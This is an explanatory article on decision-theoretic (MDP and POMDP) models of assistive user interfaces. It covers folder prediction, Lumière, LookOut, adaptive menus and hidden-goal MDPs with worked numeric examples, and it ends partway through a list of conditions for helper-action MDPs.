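# Single-agent decision models of assistance in human-computer interaction, and their limits compared with two-agent models

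## Decision models and the parts of an assisted task

An assistive interface is software that observes what a person does and acts on that person's behalf. Examples include phone keyboards that propose the next word, menus that move frequently used commands to the top, and email clients that suggest a reply. Researchers in human-computer interaction have built such systems with hand-written rules, statistical prediction and, more recently, large language models. In *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026) find that these systems lack a unified conception of assistance, and propose decision theory as a common language.

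Decision theory models assistance as a sequence of choices under uncertainty, with either one or two decision-makers. In a single-agent model, only the assistant makes decisions, and the user's behaviour is part of the assistant's environment. In a two-agent model, the user makes decisions too. The single-agent model has become prominent in human-computer interaction, largely because it is simple to state and has many ready-made solvers.

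### User, assistant and task

Gori and colleagues divide an assisted interaction into three parts. The user is the person who receives help. The task is the passive part of the interface, which changes in predictable ways when someone acts on it. The assistant is the active part, which repeatedly chooses actions that reconfigure the task to help the user. In a word processor, for example, the menu is part of the task and the component that reorders it is the assistant, even if both are in the same program.

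The running example is a person who wants to open a file and has to click through a tree of folders to reach it. The assistant does not know which folder the person wants, but it can offer a shortcut. The user is the person clicking, the task is the folder tree and the dialog box that displays it, and the assistant is the component that picks the shortcuts.

*Fewer Clicks and Less Frustration* (Bao, Herlocker and Dietterich, 2006) describes FolderPredictor, a working system that changed the Windows dialog for opening and saving files. It kept a weight for every folder the user had visited while working on a given project, let old weights decay, and used the weights to choose three folders. The dialog opened in the first of them and showed all three as icons at the side. On records from two professors and two graduate students, FolderPredictor cut the average distance to the right folder by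 49.9 per cent. Distance here is the length of the shortest path from the predicted folders to the one the user finally chose, so the measure assumes that the user knows where the file is and never opens a wrong folder.

FolderPredictor made one prediction per dialog. If the user ignored it and began to click elsewhere, the system did not use that information. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) addressed the same problem but let the assistant revise its suggestions after every click, which turns a single prediction into a sequence of decisions.

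### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model of one agent that acts again and again in a world it can fully see. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by four objects:

- S, the set of states. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, as far as the model is concerned.
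- A, the set of actions open to the agent.
- T, the transition function. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
- R, the reward function. R(s, a) is the immediate reward, on average, for taking action a in state s. Costs are negative rewards.

In the version by Fern and colleagues, a state consists of the user's current folder and the three folders on offer. An assistant action is a choice of three folders, and the reward is minus the number of clicks. Their data came from a tree of 226 folders. The assistant picks one first recommendation and an unordered pair of others, so it has 225 × (224 choose 2) possible actions, or about 5.6 million. Even a small desktop problem can therefore be too large to write out state by state.

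A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a | s). "Always offer the folder used last" is a policy. So is "offer nothing". To compare policies one needs a score, and the usual score is the return, the sum of rewards collected over the whole interaction. Chance plays a part in the transitions, so one averages over the ways in which things could go and speaks of the expected return. When an interaction has no fixed end, the modeller multiplies each later reward by a further factor γ between 0 and 1, which keeps the sum finite:

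E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the expected discounted sum of rewards, with discount factor γ, equals the expected undiscounted sum for an interaction that stops after each step with probability 1 − γ. Solving an MDP means finding a policy with the highest expected return.

A miniature folder tree, with invented numbers, shows the parts at work. A folder called Course contains Presentations and Homework. Presentations contains Part 1 and Part 2, and Homework contains Hw 1. Suppose for the moment that the assistant knows that the user wants Hw 1, and that the user stands in Course. Without help the user needs two clicks, a return of −2. If the assistant shows a shortcut to Hw 1, the user takes it with probability 0.8 and arrives in one click. With probability 0.2 the user overlooks it, opens Homework by hand and needs one click more. The expected return of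 offering the shortcut is therefore

−1 + 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) = −1.2

and the assistant should offer it. The first term is the immediate reward. The other two are the values of the states that might follow, each weighted by its transition probability.

Value iteration, a standard solution method, repeats this calculation for every state. It starts with the value of every state at zero and then sweeps through the states, computing

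V_t(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) V_{t−1}(s′) ]

where V_t(s) is the best expected return obtainable from s in t more steps. The sweeps stop when the values have almost ceased to change. There is a guarantee attached: if no value moved by as much as ε in the last sweep, then the policy that picks the best action according to those values falls short of the optimum by at most 2εγ/(1 − γ) in any state. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 that is 0.18 of a click.

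### The Markov property and stationarity

Value iteration leans on two assumptions, and much of the dispute about single-agent models turns on whether users satisfy them.

The first is the Markov property, which holds when the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Whether it holds depends on what the modeller includes in the state. Suppose that the user of the folder tree accepts a shortcut with probability 0.9 if the previous one was right and 0.4 if it was wrong. If the state records only the current folder and the current shortcuts, the formula above allows just one probability of acceptance, which will be wrong for at least one of the two histories. The usual repair is state augmentation, which means adding the missing variable (here, whether the last shortcut was right) to the state. This restores the Markov property but enlarges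 the state space.

Stationarity is a separate requirement that the transition probabilities stay the same over time. If the user in the example takes shortcuts with probability 0.8 this month and 0.3 next month, for reasons that no variable in the state captures, the transition function has changed. Offering the shortcut to Hw 1 then takes an average of 1.7 clicks instead of 1.2. Value iteration uses the same T in every sweep, so its values for later steps are right only if T still holds at those steps.

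Learning methods have a similar weakness. In reinforcement learning, the agent estimates good actions by trial and error, using experience gathered at different times. Old experience becomes misleading once the probabilities change. Gori and colleagues note that then the usual guarantees that the agent will converge on the best policy no longer hold. An agent that quickly discounts old experience may still keep up well enough if the change is slow.

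The word "stationary" also describes policies that use the same rule at every step. Kaelbling and colleagues cite a classic result that, for MDPs with fixed probabilities, discounted rewards and no set end, some stationary policy is optimal from every starting state. An assistant in such a world can therefore use one rule throughout.

### Acting on a belief

So far the assistant knew that the user wanted Hw 1, but a real assistant rarely knows the user's goal. An MDP cannot represent uncertainty about the current state, but a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) can. It keeps the four objects of the MDP and adds a set Ω of observations that the agent may receive and an observation function O, where O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. In the folder case, the user's goal becomes a part of the state that is hidden from the assistant,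 and the user's clicks are observations that carry information about it.

One observation is seldom enough to act on, since a click on Course is consistent with many goals. The agent therefore keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that a properly computed belief is a sufficient statistic for the past, meaning that the agent could learn nothing more about the current state from the full record of actions and observations. Beliefs thus have the Markov property even where single observations lack it, and one can treat a POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs. But beliefs vary continuously, so there are infinitely many of them, which makes the problem far harder to solve exactly.

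Acting as if the most probable state were true can lead an assistant to a worse choice than weighing every state by its probability. In the miniature tree, suppose the assistant believes that the user wants Part 1 with probability 0.4, Part 2 with 0.3 and Hw 1 with 0.3, and must choose the folder in which the dialog opens. Opening in Part 1, the most likely goal, takes no clicks if the user wants Part 1, two if the user wants Part 2 and four if the user wants Hw 1, an average of 1.8. Opening in Presentations takes one click for either part and three for Hw 1, an average of 1.6. Presentations is the better choice even though the assistant is certain that it is not the user's destination. Bao and colleagues built this reasoning into FolderPredictor, so it often recommends a parent folder.

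Now the dialog opens in Presentations, and the user first clicks up to Course. To learn from this click, the assistant needs a user model, an explicit description of how the user chooses actions. Suppose a user who wants Hw 1 moves up with probability 0.9, and a user who wants one of the two parts does so only by mistake, with probability 0.1. Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's prior probability by the probability of the click given that goal, then rescales the products to sum to one.

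| Goal | Belief before | Probability of moving up | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Part 2 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Hw 1 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.79 |

The products sum to 0.34, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. Fern and colleagues use this update. The general POMDP formula also accounts for hidden states that change between observations, but here the goal does not change, so that step is unnecessary.

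This one click changes the best single shortcut to show in Course from Part 1 to Hw 1. If the user still takes a correct shortcut with probability 0.8 and makes no more slips, showing Hw 1 reduces the expected number of clicks from 2 to about 1.37, while showing Part 1 would reduce it only to about 1.91. This result depends on the user model being accurate. A user who likes to go up to Course to look around before choosing would make the same click, and the assistant would draw the wrong conclusion from it with some confidence.

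A POMDP also accounts for the value of information. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that the framework does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, since most do some of both. An assistant could ask "presentations or homework?", which would require an extra click, and the same calculation of expected return would determine whether the answer is worth that click.

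### What counts as assistance

Nothing so far makes the agent helpful. An MDP agent maximises whatever reward the designer writes down, and a shortcut-picker that earned its reward from advertising would fit the definitions just as well. Gori and colleagues, following earlier work in robotics and machine learning, define assistance by whose reward is at stake. Let π_U be the user's policy, π_A the assistant's policy, and r_U,k the reward that the user experiences at step k. The user's expected cumulative reward is

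J_U(π_U, π_A) = E[ Σ_k r_U,k ]

and the best assistance is the policy π_A that makes J_U as large as possible. Fern and colleagues adopt the same standard when they count all rewards, including those that follow the assistant's own actions, from the side of the person who receives the help.

The definition leaves open what the user's reward is, and FolderPredictor shows that this choice can change which system assists better. Windows on its own opened the dialog in exactly the right folder in about half of all cases, more often than FolderPredictor did. But about 40 per cent of the Windows cases took more than three clicks, while about 90 per cent of FolderPredictor's took fewer than three. FolderPredictor therefore gives better assistance if the reward is based on clicks, but Windows does if it is based on opening exactly the right folder. Bao and colleagues also suspected that repeatedly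 landing in the wrong folder frustrates people even when the right one is close by, which a count of clicks does not measure.

In practice the assistant has no direct access to r_U,k, so the designer supplies a substitute or the assistant infers one from the user's behaviour. Gori and colleagues also allow for an assistant deliberately given a different reward from the user's, such as one that favours long-term gains when the user prefers quick ones. Whether this counts as assistance depends on which of the two rewards one considers the user's own.

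The assistant's score depends on both its own policy and the user's. If the user never looks at shortcuts, even the best choice of shortcut adds nothing to the score. But an MDP has only one agent and one policy to choose, so the model must represent the user's policy in some other way. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the environment as everything outside the agent. Under that definition, the user is part of the environment, and the user's habits, such as the 0.8 chance of taking a shortcut, are probabilities in the transition function. The alternative is to treat the user as a second decision-maker in a stochastic game, where the user has their own actions, observations and rewards and may choose differently because of what the assistant does.

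## The user as part of the environment

A modeller who treats the user as part of the environment has to convert the user's habits into transition probabilities. The conversion needs only the rules for multiplying and adding probabilities. Take one round of the folder dialog, starting at the moment when the assistant chooses:

1. The situation is s, and the assistant takes action a, for instance by displaying a shortcut. The task changes to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). Here s′ is the same folder as before, with an extra icon beside it.
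2. The user looks at s′ and takes an action u with probability π_U(u | s′). The user may click the icon or open a subfolder.
3. The task changes again, to s″, with probability P(s″ | s′, u).

The probability of any particular path from s through s′ and u to s″ is the product of these three. For its next choice the assistant needs only s″, so the modeller adds up the products over all user actions and all intermediate situations:

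T(s″ | s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) Σ_u π_U(u | s′) P(s″ | s′, u)

The left side is an ordinary transition function. The user's policy is inside the sum on the right, and once the modeller computes the sum or measures its result, no symbol for the user remains. Gori and colleagues describe the user as "absorbed in the world". They begin the round with the user's move instead of the assistant's, but the moves still alternate, so the formula holds as long as the modeller counts from one assistant decision to the next.

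The reward is averaged in the same way. If each click gives a reward of −1, then R(s, a) is minus the average number of clicks the user makes before the assistant's next turn, and that average also depends on π_U.

In this formula, the user can react to the assistant because the icon is part of s′. But the user's policy can depend only on s′, so if a bad suggestion from last week still discourages the user, s′ must include that suggestion.

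The summing also discards information. Suppose a slow network displays the icon in time in 87.5 per cent of rounds, and the user clicks it in 80 per cent of those. The shortcut then succeeds with probability 0.875 × 0.8 = 0.7. The probability is also 0.7 for a more reluctant user who always gets the icon at once but clicks it only 70 per cent of the time. An assistant that only has to predict how often its shortcuts succeed can ignore this difference, but it matters to a designer considering a faster network, which would help only the first user. To predict the effect of that change, the designer needs an explicit user model from which to recompute the sum. A single-agent model may contain one, but doesn't need it if the assistant learns from experience what tends to follow each of its actions.

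### When an offer pays

Suppose that the folder the user wants is three clicks away and that the assistant knows which folder it is. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Without an offer, the user needs 3 clicks. If the assistant offers a shortcut, the user takes it with probability 0.7 and arrives in 1 click. Otherwise the user spends one click closing the offer and then browses by hand, which makes 4. Offering therefore costs on average

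0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9 clicks

and saves 1.1 clicks compared with staying silent.

The offer can save clicks on average even if the user is less likely to accept it. With acceptance probability q, the average number of clicks is q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 3q, which is less than 3 whenever q is greater than one third. An accepted offer saves 2 clicks and a refused one adds 1, so making the offer saves clicks on average as long as there are fewer than two refusals for every acceptance.

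The single number q is all that the assistant needs to know about the user here, provided that q stays the same.

### Lumière and LookOut

Researchers in human-computer interaction weighed gains against losses in this way well before they planned whole sequences of actions. Microsoft Research began the Lumière project in 1993. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a prototype for the spreadsheet program Excel. The prototype tracked the user's mouse and keyboard actions and inferred which of about 40 problems the user might be having. Its user model was a Bayesian network, a graph of variables linked by conditional probabilities. The network connected the user's needs and expertise with behavior such as wandering through several menus, pausing suddenly or undoing a command.

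The program used these signs to compute the probability of each need and the probability that the user wanted help at that moment. When the probability of wanting help passed a threshold, the program offered help in a small window. Users could adjust the threshold with a control in the window. If they ignored the offer, the window displayed a brief apology and closed.

Before building the network, the team ran a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person plays the part of the software. Experts in another room watched the screens of Excel users and typed advice. The experts were typically unsure what a user wanted. When they guessed wrong, users often took the advice seriously anyway and began to experiment with the features it described. The experts saw this as confirmation that they had guessed right and kept giving similar advice.

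The mistake is to ignore that, in the composed transition function, the user's action depends on s′, which includes the advice on the screen, as well as on the user's goal. Suppose an expert gives probability 0.3 to the goal of making a chart, suggests the chart menu, and sees the user open it. If the expert assumes that people who want a chart open the menu with probability 0.6 and everyone else with probability 0.1, Bayes' rule raises the belief to 0.72. But if the suggestion leads everyone to open the menu with probability 0.6, whatever their goal, the click is no evidence about the goal and the belief should stay at 0.3. These figures are invented, but Horvitz and colleagues observed the same error. A single-agent model can avoid it if the modeller lets the user's policy depend on what the assistant has displayed.

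A descendant of the prototype was released in January 1997 as the Office Assistant in Microsoft Office '97. It covered thousands of user goals, but it had no lasting profile of the user and considered only the most recent events. It also lacked Lumière's rule for deciding when to offer help unasked, so its inferences about the user's needs appeared only when the user requested help.

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), gave that decision a general form. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the software may start an action. Horvitz lists twelve principles for such interfaces, among them that the software should consider its uncertainty about the user's goals and keep the cost of poor guesses low. The calculation at the centre compares acting (A) with not acting (¬A) when the user has a certain goal G with probability p:

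expected utility of acting = p u(A, G) + (1 − p) u(A, ¬G)

expected utility of not acting = p u(¬A, G) + (1 − p) u(¬A, ¬G)

The two are equal at a threshold p*, and the software should act whenever p is higher. Write B for the benefit of wanted help, u(A, G) − u(¬A, G), and L for the loss from unwanted help, u(¬A, ¬G) − u(A, ¬G). Then

p* = L / (L + B)

In the folder case B is 2 clicks and L is 1, which gives one third again.

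Horvitz lets these utilities vary with the circumstances. An interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating on another task. If closing an unwanted offer took 2 clicks instead of 1, the folder threshold would rise from one third to one half. A user in a hurry loses more when help fails to appear, so the threshold falls.

The software can also ask before it acts. If answering a question takes as much effort as half a click, asking takes 1.5 clicks of effort when the user wants the shortcut and 3.5 when they don't. The best choice is to stay silent when p is below one quarter, ask when it is between one quarter and one half, and offer the shortcut without asking when it is above one half.

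Horvitz tried out the principles in LookOut, a scheduling add-on for the email program Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that the user would want the calendar. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. When it could not work out the day and time, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. Data from several users showed that people preferred to spend more time reading longer messages before accepting help, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those messages. The framework is still taught, and Mutlu's lecture slides on interaction design call it foundational for proactive systems.

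### From single decisions to sequences

LookOut kept learning from the user, but its expected utilities covered only the immediate effects of acting, asking or waiting. Gori and colleagues call this approach myopic and contrast it with sequential models, in which an action may bring benefits only after several steps.

In a variant of the folder case, the assistant does not know which project the user is working on, so its shortcuts are poor and the user accepts only 30 per cent of them. Offering a shortcut then takes the user 3.1 clicks on average, against 3 if the assistant stays silent, so silence is better. The assistant could also ask about the project, which takes the user 2 clicks to answer and raises acceptance to 70 per cent. For a single dialog, asking first takes 2 + 1.9 = 3.9 clicks, which is worse than silence. Over ten dialogs on the same project, it takes 2 + 19 = 21 clicks,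 against 30 for silence. A myopic assistant, which looks only one dialog ahead, will never ask. Value iteration finds the better plan because it adds the value of the next state to the immediate reward.

Sequential single-agent models then spread through interface research because they need few components. *Adaptive Human-Computer Interaction Strategies Through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) represents the whole interaction with five symbols, the four of an MDP plus the discount factor. The state includes the user's input and preferences, the actions are the system's responses, and the reward is the quality of the user's experience, but no symbol represents the user's own policy.

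A designer who has specified these components can pass them to an existing solver. If the transition probabilities are unknown, the designer can use reinforcement learning, which needs only a record of situations, actions, results and rewards. The designer does not have to explain the user's behavior.

The reward is equally flexible. It can represent typing speed, accuracy, completion time, fatigue or mental effort, and Gori and colleagues note that in theory it can represent any design goal that can be expressed as a reward. This makes the model easy to use in different applications, though much depends on the choice of reward.

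When the environment includes a person, an assistant that learns purely by trial and error exposes that person to its errors. One way to avoid this is to train the assistant on a simulated user first.

### Adaptive menus

*Adapting User Interfaces with Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Todi, Bailly and colleagues, 2021) treats the user as part of the environment of an assistant that rearranges menus. Moving a command to the top of a menu makes it quicker to reach, but a user who remembers the old position will look there first and be slower. The assistant therefore has to predict how the user will react, and it plans several changes ahead.

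Each state describes both the menu and the user. The menu part is an ordered list of items and separators, with a table that marks which items are related in meaning. The user part holds estimates of what the user remembers and wants. For memory, Todi and colleagues simplified a formula from ACT-R, a psychological theory of cognition that researchers run as a computer program. Every item has an activation at a given menu position,

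B = Σ_j (T − T_j)^(−0.5)

where T is the present time and T_j is the time of the j-th selection of that item at that position. Frequent and recent selections make B larger. The estimate of what the user wants is simpler: it is the share of clicks that each command received in the previous session.

The assistant can move an item, swap two items, add or remove a separator, move a group, swap two groups, or leave the menu alone. A menu with 15 items and up to 8 separators allows more than 500 such changes, so there can be some 60 billion possible sequences of four changes.

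The reward for a change is the predicted saving in selection time, averaged over the items according to how much the user wants them. The predictions come from three models of how people search a menu:

- In serial search, the user reads from the top down. Reading an item takes δ/(1 + B), where δ is the time for an unfamiliar item. If the target has moved below its expected position, the user pays a fixed surprise penalty and reads on at the slow rate δ.
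- In foraging search, the user reads the first item of each group and skips the groups that look unrelated to the target.
- In recall search, the user looks directly at any position where the target's activation is at least 0.5. If the target is no longer there, the user pays the surprise penalty, searches nearby, and falls back on serial search if that fails.

These strategies favour different menus. Serial search works best when popular items are at the top, foraging when items are in tidy groups, and recall when items stay where they were. Todi and colleagues let the designer average the three predictions, take the most optimistic one, or take the lowest and penalise any loss. The last option produces a cautious assistant that avoids harming users of any strategy.

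The surprise penalty alone is a reason to be cautious about moving items. Suppose that an unfamiliar item takes 300 milliseconds to read, a familiar one with activation 1 takes 150, and the penalty is 500 (these numbers are also invented). The assistant swaps the items at positions 3 and 8, and the user searches serially. Finding the promoted item now takes five fewer readings, which saves 750 milliseconds. Finding the demoted item takes at least 500 + 5 × 300 = 2,000 milliseconds longer. At first, the swap saves time overall only if the user wants the promoted item at least about 2.7 times as often as the demoted one. As the user learns the new positions, the extra delay from surprise and slower reading disappears. An assistant with a short horizon would therefore reject some changes that would save time in the long run.

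To search the possible sequences, Todi and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method known from game-playing programs. It builds a tree of possible futures, but only explores the promising parts. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Starting from the current menu, the program walks down the tree. At every branching it picks the change with the highest value of r_j/n_j + C √(ln n_i / n_j). Here r_j is the total reward so far from change j, n_j is the number of times the search has tried it, n_i is the number of visits to the menu before the change, and C is 1/√2. The fraction favours changes that have done well, and the square root favours changes that the search has seldom tried.
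2. At the end of the walk, it adds a new change to the tree.
3. It continues with random changes up to a fixed horizon and adds up the rewards that the search models predict.
4. It credits the total to every change along the path.

After a few hundred iterations the assistant carries out the change with the best average.

The composed transition function never appears in this program as a table. Instead, whenever a simulated change becomes visible to the user, the program generates a session of clicks from the user's estimated interests and updates the activations. That amounts to drawing one sample from T. (In their section on menus, Todi and colleagues apply the name "transition function" to the formula in step 1. That formula governs which branches the search explores and has no bearing on how the user changes.)

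The state of this model therefore already includes the user's memory, which is a case of state augmentation. The user gets faster with practice and slower after a rearrangement, but follows fixed rules given what the state records. To have the Markov property, the state must include the times of the clicks and not only the activations, because two equal activations can decay at different rates. For example, an item selected once, 1 time unit ago, and an item selected twice, both times about 4 units ago, each have activation 1. Twelve units later, the first item's activation has fallen to 0.28, while the second's is 0.5 and the user can still recall its position.

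The state omits other changes in the user. The simulated clicks follow the interests of the last observed session, so the planner does not account for future changes in the user's work, although it can respond after they happen. The search strategies also have fixed rules. If a user notices that the menu keeps moving and stops relying on memory altogether, the state does not include that decision. The cautious setting partly protects against this because it allows for several strategies at once.

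In tests with simulated users, the planner found an improvement in 92.7 per cent of trials. Todi and colleagues also trained a neural network to estimate the value of a menu directly, without simulating what follows. This version succeeded in 89.6 per cent of trials, and for plans ten steps deep it took about 8 seconds instead of 39. Success meant a shorter predicted selection time. Because the predictions came from the same models of user search that guided the planning, the tests measured how well the planner worked but could not have revealed an error in those models.

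The study with people is better evidence. Eighteen participants made 6,480 selections from 15-item menus that either stayed the same, adapted to click frequency or followed the planner. Selections took an average of 2,162 milliseconds with the planned menus, 2,283 with the static ones and 2,298 with the frequency-based ones. The planned menus were 5 to 6 per cent faster than the other two, and both differences were statistically significant. The difference between the static and frequency-based menus was not. For targets below the top three positions, the planned menus' advantage over the frequency-based ones grew to about a third of a second. Fifteen participants noticed that the frequency-based menus were changing, but only two understood how, and participants complained that the reordering was confusing.

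Some features of the study favoured the planner. The menus started in random order, so the static menu was a weaker baseline than one arranged by a careful designer. The planner acted after each of three blocks, so participants experienced at most two rounds of adaptation per menu. The experimenters also told participants which item to select, following a fixed frequency distribution for each menu, which kept the participants' interests constant. The results support planning with a model of memory over sorting by frequency, but only for users whose interests do not change.

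### Later interfaces of the same kind

Todi and colleagues could rely on decades of research into how people search menus. Most interfaces have no comparable user model, so more recent work has looked for substitutes. *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning on synthetic users to train a rule for choosing which interface setting to try next. The method is meant to apply general experience from many simulated users to a real one so that it can adapt in real time, rather than to model any one person perfectly. Other researchers give the simulated user its own learning process, which makes it a second agent.

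*Integrating Human Feedback into a Reinforcement Learning-Based Framework for Adaptive User Interfaces* (Gaspar-Figueiredo, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025) extends the MDP from menus to whole interfaces. The assistant can change the layout, font size, amount of content, colour theme and style of the navigation menu. The state combines a description of the interface with data about the user, the device and the surroundings, including the noise level. The reward combines general predictive models of user experience with a preference model for each individual. Users train the preference model by judging example adaptations before they use the live system.

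Thirty-three people tried the resulting interfaces in an e-learning application and a trip planner, and Gaspar-Figueiredo and colleagues report a significantly better user experience than with non-adaptive versions. An earlier study by the same group found no statistically significant benefit when the experimenter supplied the feedback for everyone. The contrast suggests that personal feedback matters, but the newer study had no group that used adaptive interfaces without personal feedback, so it cannot separate the effect of personal feedback from that of adaptation. Users have more influence here than in the menu study because their judgements shape the reward. In the formal model, however, the assistant is still the only decision-maker, and the users' judgements are fixed data by the time it starts to act.

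## The user as a hidden goal

The adaptive menus of Todi and colleagues planned several changes ahead but took the user's interests from past sessions. LookOut estimated what the user wanted at the moment but looked only one decision ahead. Fern and colleagues combined planning ahead with estimating the user's current goal. Their assistant revises its estimate after every action and uses it to plan. Their model is the strongest form of the single-agent model because it includes an explicit user model and comes with proofs of how hard assistance is and how well a simple rule can do.

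### The hidden-goal MDP

A hidden-goal MDP is a POMDP in which the user's goal is the only thing the assistant cannot see. It has the following parts:

- S, the states of the world, and G, a finite set of goals that the user might have.
- A, the user's actions, and A′, the assistant's actions, which usually include doing nothing.
- T(s, g, a, s′) and R(s, g, a), the transition probabilities and rewards. They cover the actions of both parties and may depend on the goal.
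- π(a | s, g), the probability that a user with goal g takes action a in state s.
- I_S and I_G, the probabilities of the possible starting states and goals.

Each episode starts with a randomly drawn starting state and goal, and the goal stays the same throughout. The user and the assistant take turns until one of them reaches the goal or time runs out. Fern and colleagues called this model an assistant POMDP in a shorter 2007 version of their paper.

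If the assistant knew the goal, it would face an ordinary MDP whose transition function includes the user's policy for that goal. A hidden-goal MDP is therefore a collection of MDPs, one for each goal, that have the same states. The assistant spends the whole episode in one of them without knowing which. The folder data has 226 possible destinations, and so 226 MDPs.

The user's policy does not have to be good, but it depends only on the current state and the goal, while the assistant acts on its belief.

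### Where the user model comes from

Each time the user acts, the assistant applies the Bayesian update from the earlier folder example:

P(g | history and a) = P(g | history) × π(a | s, g) / Z

where Z is the rescaling factor. The assistant's own actions leave the belief unchanged. If the assistant can see only how the world changed and not what the user did, it adds up the probabilities of all the user actions that could have caused the change.

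The folder example used invented values for the user's policy π. A working assistant can estimate them by counting the user's actions, since each episode ends at the goal and so reveals it. But counts are sparse at first, so a new assistant would be of little use for a long time.

Fern and colleagues fill the gap by assuming that users are nearly rational. Let Q(a, s, g) be the expected return if the user takes action a and then acts optimally, without help, to reach g. The initial user model is a Boltzmann distribution:

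π̂(a | s, g) = exp(K · Q(a, s, g)) / Z(s, g)

The user is more likely to choose better actions, and the constant K determines how much more likely. A user in Presentations who wants Hw 1 needs three clicks in total if the first is right (up, Homework, Hw 1), and five if they first open Part 1 or Part 2 by mistake. A user who wants Part 1 needs one click if the first is right and three if it is wrong. The table shows the results for three values of K, with the same prior belief of 0.30 in Hw 1 as before.

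| K | Moves up if the goal is Hw 1 | Moves up if the goal is Part 1 or 2 | Belief in Hw 1 after the click |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

With K = 0, the user clicks at random and the assistant learns nothing. A single click is almost enough to identify the user's goal when K = 2. If K is too high for the actual user, the assistant will treat ordinary slips as strong evidence about the goal.

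Fern and colleagues use the formula only as a starting point, treating it as a number of imaginary past observations and adding real ones as they come in. Suppose the prior counts as ten observations and K is 1, so that 7.9 of the ten are moves up. If a user who wants Hw 1 then moves up on only five of ten real visits, the estimate falls to (7.9 + 5)/20, or about 0.64. The assistant can thus learn a user's habits, such as always choosing the same one of two equally short routes.

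This learning covers how users pursue goals but not which goals exist. The designer must list those in advance.

### Averaging over goals

Given a belief, the assistant still has to choose an action. Planning over beliefs is slow, and the user model changes after every episode, so the assistant would have to solve the problem again each time. Fern and colleagues use a shortcut known as QMDP. It first solves the MDP for each goal separately, which gives Q_g(s, a), the expected return of assistant action a if the goal is g and the assistant knows it. It then averages these values over the belief:

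H(s, a) = Σ_g P(g | history) Q_g(s, a)

and picks the action with the highest average. As when the dialog opened in Presentations, this need not be the best action for any single goal.

The average is flawed because every Q_g comes from a problem in which the assistant knows the goal. Using it amounts to assuming that all uncertainty will vanish after the next step, so information has no value. Asking the user a question scores the same as pausing, if both carry the same penalty.

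In an invented example, two folders are equally likely and the assistant can show only one shortcut per dialog. The right shortcut takes the user 1 click. The wrong one takes 4, because the user has to close it and browse. If the assistant asks "which one?", the user answers with 1 click, and the assistant can then show the right shortcut. The assistant can also pause briefly while the user does nothing, which counts as 0.1 click.

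- Showing either shortcut takes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 clicks on average.
- Asking takes 1 + 1 = 2 clicks, and is the best choice.
- QMDP scores the pause at 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 clicks, because for each goal taken separately the assistant would then show the right shortcut.

QMDP picks the pause. Afterwards the belief is the same as before, so it picks the pause again, and so on without end.

If the user keeps working during the pause, however, their clicks give the assistant the information it failed to ask for. Fern and colleagues argue that this is the normal case, since people who pursue a goal usually reveal it quickly. It is then sensible for the assistant to wait while the goal is unclear and help once it has evidence. The method fails when users do little until the assistant acts, or when their early actions look the same for every goal.

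A limited search ahead can bring the value of information back into the calculation. The program simulates an assistant action and the user's response, updates the belief, and only then applies a simple heuristic. One heuristic, policy rollout, assumes that the assistant acts once and the user then finishes alone. In the example, one step of search with this heuristic scores asking at 2 clicks, showing a shortcut at 2.5 and pausing at 2.6, so the assistant asks. Fern and colleagues expected a small amount of search to handle questions, but none of their experiments included questions.

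### How hard optimal assistance is

Fern and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a hidden-goal MDP is not much easier to solve than a general POMDP, even though only one thing is hidden and it never changes. Deciding whether some assistant policy achieves a given expected reward within a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a fully predictable effect on the world. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and no known algorithm solves them in polynomial time.

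The proof turns a known PSPACE-complete problem into a problem of assistance. The known problem is to decide whether a logical formula is true when its variables alternate between "for every x" and "there is a y". Take the formula

for every x there is a y such that (x or y) and (not x or not y)

Each of the two clauses in brackets becomes a possible goal, and the user secretly picks one at random. The user then sets x by flipping a coin, and the assistant sets y. The reward is 1 if the secret clause is true. Here the assistant can always get this reward by setting y to the opposite of x, which makes both clauses true, so the formula is true.

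If the second clause were "not y", the formula would be false. The assistant could still satisfy both clauses when x is true, but only one when x is false, so its expected reward would be at most 0.75. In general, the assistant can expect a reward of 1 exactly when the formula is true. An efficient method for finding the best assistance would therefore also efficiently decide whether any such formula is true.

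The users in this proof act at random, and their actions reveal nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. The result rules out an efficient method that works for every hidden-goal MDP, but one could still exist for more ordinary users.

### Helper actions and the entropy bound

To get guarantees, Fern and colleagues restrict the model. In a helper-action MDP, each user action has a matching helper action. Opening a door for someone who is about to walk through it is an example, and so is showing a shortcut. If the user takes the matching action right after the help, the reward is 1. Three conditions apply:

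- The user is competent, and for each state and goal has a set of acceptable actions.
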